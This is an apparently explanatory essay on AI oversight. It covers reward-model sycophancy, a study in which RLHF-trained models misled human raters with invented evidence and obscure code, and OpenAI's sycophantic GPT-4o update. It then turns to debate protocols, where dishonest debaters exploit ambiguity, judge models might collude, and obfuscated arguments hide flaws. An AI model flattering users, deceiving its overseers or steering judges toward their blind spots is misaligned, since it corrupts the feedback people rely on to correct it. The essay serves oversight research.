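Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a language model write 64 replies endorsing each mistake and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made a chatbot more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This is only indirect evidence about people, because no human rated the replies.

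### Removing one bias at a time

Developers often respond to a known bias by penalizing it in the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this approach on answer length. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

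Lamparth and colleagues conclude that penalizing length shifted the training pressure from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them. But confidence rose only slightly compared with the loss of accuracy, and I would not rule out that a heavy penalty simply makes answers worse. A length penalty could in principle also favour sycophancy, since sycophantic replies can be shorter. In 14,375 AI replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that an AI judge classified as taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training runs, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

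They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none of the papers reported enough to tell whether the method had removed a bias or replaced it with another. Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of answers, but a new bias may appear only in the answers a chatbot writes after training on the corrected reward.

### An experiment on misled raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people even when it doesn't make it better at the task. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

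The first task uses QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and argued for it. The raters then had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage, but most people can't read 5,000 tokens in that time, so they had to skim for the relevant part.

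The second task uses APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases.

The raters were better than typical crowdworkers. For QuALITY, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a trial that removed people who blindly agreed with the model. For APPS, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. They reported their confidence that an answer was right on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Raters did not know which model had produced an answer.

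Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model with each of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on Arena visitors' general preferences. For the APPS programming experiment, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, a rule that resembles student judgement. They used human raters in that experiment only to evaluate the results.

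| Setting | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but the relative increase was about 60% on both tasks, while the models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

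A rise in a rater's false positive rate lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a rater accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the rater accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. If the false positive rate rises to 54%, the rater accepts 27 wrong answers, and only 62.5% of the accepted answers are right. The number of accepted answers also rises from 60 to 72, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

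Each false positive rate comes from only about 100 questions that both models got wrong, so the increases have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way if one rater judged each answer. But error rates rose for most raters in all three settings (71% in the first QuALITY setting, 76% in the second and 90% on APPS).

Raters' written reasons help explain the change. Before RLHF, the QuALITY model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss; one argument began by defending option A and ended by defending B. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and some contained invented evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of made-up economic statistics. On APPS, the trained model wrote tangled programs that were harder to read, so the student raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8%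 of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. These models gave more correct answers, and raters' false positives rose much less. This supports their explanation that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead raters.

### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). During training, the QuALITY model saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could usually only guess. The reward models saw none of the passage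 and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they used the newer Llama 3.1, added step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

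The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS.

The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long text either.

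The second part of this reply is reasonable, because oversight matters most where the rater can't check everything, and a reward model without the passage imitates such a rater. But in that situation the AI system normally has more information than the rater. Here the model lacked the passage too, so it had no honest way to earn a higher reward. The most informative experiment would give the full passage to the model and withhold it from the reward model. Chandna and colleagues gave the passage either to both or to neither, so their work doesn't settle whether a model that could answer correctly would learn to do so when the reward model can't check the answer.

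Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human part of the study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models stands. But it is weak evidence of how often normal training produces such models. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

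The best-documented case of this is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

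OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's view, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the new signal probably amplified that preference. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

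OpenAI had tested the update before release. It did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

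The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If people like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will score well on both. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

Hired raters might not have made the same mistake as the users in the GPT-4o case. A user who has described a quarrel with a friend has an interest in hearing that the friend was wrong, while a contractor reading the conversation does not. The case is therefore strong evidence about user feedback but weaker evidence about paid labelling.

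### What helps raters

More effort alone doesn't seem to prevent these errors. Wen and colleagues' programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests, but still made more errors. The QuALITY raters used their full three minutes with both models. The study did not vary the time limit, so it didn't test whether an extra hour would help. More time presumably helps with QuALITY, where people without a time limit could agree on the answers. But the answer key can't be used to prove this, because it consists of those people's own answers.

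Wen and colleagues did not compare raters with different levels of skill. Their students could program and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. They lacked well-chosen tests, since the benchmark's tests caught every one of these programs. A tool that suggests difficult test cases might therefore help more than a longer time limit. In the GPT-4o case, expert testers noticed something that did not show up in users' ratings, though the testers couldn't say exactly what it was.

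The most direct form of AI help is a critique, in which a model lists possible faults in an answer before the rater judges it. OpenAI researchers reported that critiques helped people find faults in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and bugs in code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). According to Wen and colleagues, the 2022 study tested its method on subtle, misleading errors, but most studies of AI help for raters have not. Without such tests, a critique may look useful because it catches mistakes that a careful rater would have found anyway.

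To improve accuracy, critiques also have to turn raters against wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the rater who accepts 45 right answers and 27 wrong ones reads critiques and then rejects half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The share of accepted answers that are right goes from 62.5% back up to 77%. If the critiques also persuade the rater to reject a fifth of the right ones, the share is 73%. If they raise equally convincing objections to every answer, the share stays at 62.5% and the rater accepts fewer answers. So a study of critiques should report how many right answers raters reject because of them, as well as how many faults they find.

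Developers could also try to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input, on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

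## The argument for debate and what it asks of the judge

A critique can mislead a rater as easily as the answer it attacks, because nobody gets to reply to it. Debate adds the reply, then a reply to the reply, and so on until one side has nothing more to say. Irving and colleagues hope that this will let people supervise systems that know far more than they do. Their argument needs five premises:

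1. The case for a false answer contains a mistake.
2. The opposing debater can find the mistake.
3. The opposing debater can narrow the dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge gets that step right.
5. Training produces debaters who argue this way.

If all five hold, a debater who defends a false answer loses, so debaters trained to win will tell the truth.

The argument works best in mathematics. Suppose Alice claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The rules require her to split her claim in two, so she says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so at least one must be wrong. Bob knows there are only four primes up to 10 and challenges that half. Alice splits it again, into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the claim about 6 to 10, and they go on until Alice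 has to say that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3, and Bob wins. Counting the primes up to a million would take about 20 splits, but the judge would still only have to check that each pair of halves adds up and test one number.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same process might settle a dispute about code. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

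However, some false answers can't be traced to a single wrong step. A forecast may use twenty weak pieces of evidence, all reported correctly but weighed badly. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater should summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work if the pieces of evidence can be added up, but aren't sure that it works otherwise.

### The analogy with complexity theory

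Irving and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about computers. Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. Computers can solve some problems quickly. For others, nobody knows a quick method, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of turns.

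In the theorem, a quick computer program $H$ takes the place of the human judge. Alice can win a debate about question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means that Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob answers ($x_1$), she has a reply ($x_2$), and so on, until the judge decides for her. Without any statements, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve itself. One statement lets it also settle problems whose solutions it can check. Each further statement adds harder problems, and Irving and colleagues prove that with enough statements, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE.

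"AI Safety via Debate" calls its theorem an analogy, because real debaters do not have unlimited computing power and human judges make mistakes. The theorem also allows the judge to be chosen to suit each problem. It therefore proves that a good enough judge exists for each problem, but not that people are good enough.

### A threshold of judge ability

Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judge ability, the debaters' ability is practically the only limit on what debate can settle. They don't know whether people are above that threshold.

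A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether debate rewards honesty. Suppose a liar can defend a false answer in ten ways, each ending in a different final question for the judge. The judge picks the right side 90% of the time on nine of them and 40% of the time on the tenth. The average is 85%, but a liar who has learned the judge's habits will always steer the debate to the tenth question and win 60% of the time. Training would then reward lying. For honesty to be the best policy, the judge has to be right more often than not on every final question that a liar can reach.

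The main experiment in the 2018 paper shows a mild form of this problem. Its judge was an image classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Part of the improvement came from having to choose between two digits instead of ten. With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. The liar's successes were concentrated on 8 and 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not point to a gap that an 8 would have filled.

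The judge's existing beliefs could have a similar effect. Debaters have no reason to argue for a premise that both of them accept. If the judge rejects that premise, a correct refutation that depends on it may not persuade them. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies including training judges, using several of them, giving more weight to the better ones, and not using debate for questions that people judge badly.

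### Pinning down a dishonest debater

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that their team at OpenAI ran with human debaters in late 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, rather than a small one detectable only with statistics.

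Their early debates had few rules and didn't work reliably, even with very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked questions of their own to change the subject. Some made statements that were each true but together framed the problem misleadingly.

The team therefore made the debaters choose one disputed claim at the end of each round and argue only about that claim in the next. The verdict depended on the last round. This made it harder to change the subject, but it gave dishonest debaters a reason to use words ambiguously. In a debate about an air-filled iceberg floating in a tub, one dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow.

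If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water after the air escapes, but the total displacement stays the same and nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, a rise in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't rise. The dishonest debater could defend whichever half of the argument the honest one attacked by choosing the meaning that made that half true. Explaining the trick in a 250-character statement often failed.

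Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by adding cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know what has been said since, so it has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which meaning will be useful. If its answer differs from what the opponent says later, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy, but for people the team proposed substitutes such as debating in pairs, with one partner waiting outside the room.

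The digit experiment also suggests that making the liar commit to an answer helps the honest debater, who won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74.4% when the liar did not.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

Cross-examination does not help if the honest debater can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

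Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take impractically long. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten again. After ten rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the range containing the factor every time is about one in ten billion. The debate almost always ends with Alice truthfully saying that a particular number isn't a factor.

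The wrong answer wins this debate even though the judge makes no mistake. Bob could have shown the judge the standard test instead, but in physics or AI research he may know that an argument is wrong without having anything as convincing to offer in its place.

A judge who rejected every argument too long to check would also reject many true ones. Brown-Cohen and two colleagues had earlier proposed making debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

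### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 to solve this problem. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. She also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob finds her answer probable.

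In the example of the large number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each of Alice's claims therefore has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, and the tenth time she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding a mistake where neither debater can find it.

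Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some version of Bob can hold Alice's average gain close to zero without needing much more computing power than she has. But their upper bound on the computing power he needs grows about eightfold with each additional claim, so Alice must split her answer into only a few claims at a time. They prove only that such a Bob exists. Their method for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could carry it out. Training would have to find him some other way.

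The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can express a little doubt about many true claims. She is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a $\delta$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a $\rho\delta$ chance of being wrong, where $\rho$ is fairly small.

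Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. If 50 of those 200 are wrong, the majority disappears. When the 50 are chosen at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 1/0.25, or 4. A 1% doubt about each study therefore makes the conclusion at most 4% doubtful. But a proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could make its conclusion completely doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs instead, leaving debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

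An unstable argument loses whether it is true or false, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

The proof assumes that the human judgement at the end is always correct. It guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument, which is 1/4,096 with $\rho = 4$ and five levels. If a liar could gain more than that on average from judges' shared mistakes, the theorem would no longer ensure that honesty has the highest payoff. The honest payoff could be much larger than this minimum in practice, but nobody has shown that it would be.

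### A judge who is wrong about some unknown questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem and cite a 2025 proposal by Irving. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

Irving adds a rule to protect the debate against these mistakes. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Whenever the judge answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with his own. Suppose the judge believes that a coin is more likely to land tails after five heads, and Alice uses this belief to defend a false claim. Bob can mark questions about runs of heads and supply the right answers.

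But Bob may be the dishonest one and replace correct answers with false ones. Alice can therefore prove a true statement only if her argument would still hold without any small set of answers. This rules out an argument that depends on a single fact, though one with several independent lines of evidence might work.

Bob's list of marked questions would be too long to write out. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and, whenever a question comes up, ask the copy whether Bob may replace the answer. Testers can check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions by asking it about a random sample.

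The harder problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring a judge's error rate. Suppose a judge answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets only the 100 about runs of luck wrong, an error rate of 1%. If debaters learn to end every debate with a question about runs of luck, the judge will be wrong every time.

If $\varepsilon$ is a share of ordinary questions, Bob can mark all 100 of these and correct the judge, but he may also be able to replace every answer that an honest Alice needs. A reader who commented on Irving's proposal objected that the questions that bear on any one hard problem are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could mark all of them and Alice could never prove her case. If $\varepsilon$ is instead a share of the questions that trained debaters actually ask, Bob can replace only 1% of those answers, while the judge may be wrong on far more. Developers can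 at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, whereas they can't easily define an ordinary question.

Another objection in the comments is that nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for many important questions, because there are no known answers to compare with the judge's. The published reply suggests that developers could sometimes compare the judge's answers with those of a team of experts who had much more time. Alternatively, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI system stops making progress, then lower it a little. The reply concedes that this second option "isn't amazing". It would show how high $\varepsilon$ can go before the system stops making progress, but not how often judges are wrong. If progress stops at 2% and judges are wrong 5% of the time, developers would set $\varepsilon$ too low to protect against the judges' errors.

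### How little of a debate the judge has to inspect

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect, in the debate and the original problem, to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

The number is surprisingly small. One debater writes out every step of a long computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step it is, looks up its two inputs and its claimed result, and checks whether the result follows. For a computation with $s$ steps, this takes at most

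$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a problem with a million bits of input needs only around 20, however complex it is. That is too generous, since the number also depends on the length of the computation, but 43 bits is still very little to read.

The debate model assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge can make mistakes, each check matters more when there are fewer of them. If a judge gets each check right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a verdict based on one check is wrong 10% of the time. A verdict based on the majority of 11 checks would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. When a debate ends in a single check, no other checks can outweigh a mistake, and the debaters choose which check the judge makes.

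If only one step in a debate needs a human judgement, a developer could use the time saved to check that step more carefully. A specialist could spend an afternoon on it, or several people could judge it, though they might all make the same mistake.

Some short steps may also be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge must finally decide whether "The free functor from **Set** to **Group** is unique" follows from three other statements about functors. The judge could in principle check the logic without knowing what a functor is, but nobody knows how well people do this when a skilled debater is trying to hide a mistake from them.

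### Whether training finds honest play

Even if honest arguments can beat every lie, training still has to find them. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer face any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Developers of game-playing systems sometimes prevent such cycles by training the current version against older ones, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees stable training.

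Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was always honest, so the judges could accept anything both debaters agreed on. In training, both debaters may be dishonest. The team argued that honesty would remain the best strategy because it would still beat any lie, but they had not worked out how dishonesty on both sides would affect training. Experiments with trained AI debaters have since examined some of these questions.

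### What a safety case would assume about judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does research for an AI company and might sabotage the research by producing false results. The system runs in a data centre with no outside connection. They argue that debate training could limit how often the system gives wrong answers, and that a few wrong answers would not be disastrous in this setting.

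The argument assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they are asked in debates. Like Irving's model, it therefore depends on which questions those are. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic error. A developer would have to show that this error is limited both in the human judges and in the AI model that imitates them to judge most of the debates.

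Buhl and colleagues propose measuring the error of human judges through trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones. They admit that the results may not carry over to other kinds of question, where testers could check only for biases they already know about. They also do not know how much systematic error would be acceptable, and they worry that the model that imitates human judges could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

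They chose AI research partly because people's moral and emotional biases should matter less there, though they still expect ordinary reasoning errors. They add that an AI system may know some things only from experience with many examples and be unable to argue for them, especially in research. They also point out that prover-estimator debate doesn't stop the prover from using a word in different senses in different claims, as in the iceberg debate. A judge who sees only the last claim would not notice this.

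Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure, and say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. I think the trial debates are its weakest evidence about judges, because they would only measure errors on the questions debaters ask during the trial. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety cases in general, which is that developers use them to justify a finished system, while other safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this because the system keeps training while in use. But continued training could also teach the debaters to steer towards new questions, so a developer would have to keep testing the judges on the questions that debates now end on.

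## Debate when the judge lacks information the debaters have

A trial debate is a useful test only if the judge can't work out the answer alone. Most experiments with human judges ensure this by giving the debaters a long story that the judge can't read, so the judge depends on what the debaters choose to report. Researchers call this set-up information asymmetry.

The questions usually come from QuALITY, the data set that Wen and colleagues used to study misled raters. Most of the stories are science fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help. One question is about the main concern of an alien spaceship that has trapped its passengers. The choices are to deliver them unharmed to its masters, which is correct, or to bounty hunters. Both debaters quote the same line, in which the ship's machine warns that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The debater defending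 the wrong answer claims that bounty hunters typically make this demand. The other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes a line in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

A judge who can't see the story also can't tell whether a quotation is real. In the later experiments, software checks each quotation against the story and marks matches as verified. The judge can then trust that the words appear in the story, but not the debater's interpretation of them. A verified quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the story contradicts it, and usually only the opponent can point that out.

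Hiding the story from the judge simulates a gap in ability. A person supervising a very capable AI system would also face questions that the system can answer and the person can't, and would see only a small part of the evidence. But the judge in these experiments lacks facts rather than skill. A debater can often supply a missing fact by quoting one sentence that the judge will understand, whereas quoting one line of a proof helps much less if the judge can't follow the mathematics.

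### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworker judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers had each argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three extracts as evidence. The judges saw the story alone, with the extracts, or with both the extracts and the arguments.

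On about half of the questions, both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. So the extracts helped, but adding the arguments did not. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

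The writers had not responded to each other, which might explain the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a reply to each argument in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 32 freelance judges, kept the best 16 after a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes per judgement with the story in view. With extracts only, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. With the arguments and replies as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless at least 75% sure, the error rate was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

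Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. The researchers rated the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were answering. Some of the questions were a problem, though, because they asked for interpretations, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the entire story from the judge. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong when given 45 seconds and that all readers with unlimited time got right.

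The two debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. On each turn, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability given to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1. Giving the right answer only 1% costs 6.6 points, so judges do best by reporting their real level of confidence.

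The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the assigned answer was right half the time. They ran both protocols with human experts and with GPT-4 as the expert, and people judged every session.

| Expert | Protocol | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

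The researchers estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and its margin of error is about as large as the gap. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy.

Students acting as dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at lying, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Judges' high accuracy with GPT-4 as the consultant therefore doesn't justify relying on a single adviser, since a more capable system might lie as well as the students did.

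Human debate did better than consultancy even though debaters revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% for consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs fewer quotations. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence (46%) or the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%). In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. The error percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each protocol.

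The judges were also overconfident, which accuracy doesn't measure. In human consultancies their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start. Someone who is right 74% of the time and always says 74% scores about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. That penalty lowered the judges' average by at most about 0.2, and misplaced confidence explains the rest of the gap. They did better in human debates, averaging −0.89, but when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

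The comparison wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. Judges therefore had more practice with human debates than with questioning a consultant. The difference remained barely significant when the researchers adjusted for who was judging, but that adjustment doesn't correct for practice.

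### AI debaters with human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit as consultancies.

The human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. The debate result is close to the 89% that earlier readers of the full stories scored on hard QuALITY questions, but Khan and colleagues had removed ambiguous questions and expected full-text readers to do somewhat better on the rest. AI judges were less accurate in all three conditions, at 48%, 54% and 76%.

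Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Perhaps the debaters had already covered the main points, or the judges asked the wrong questions.

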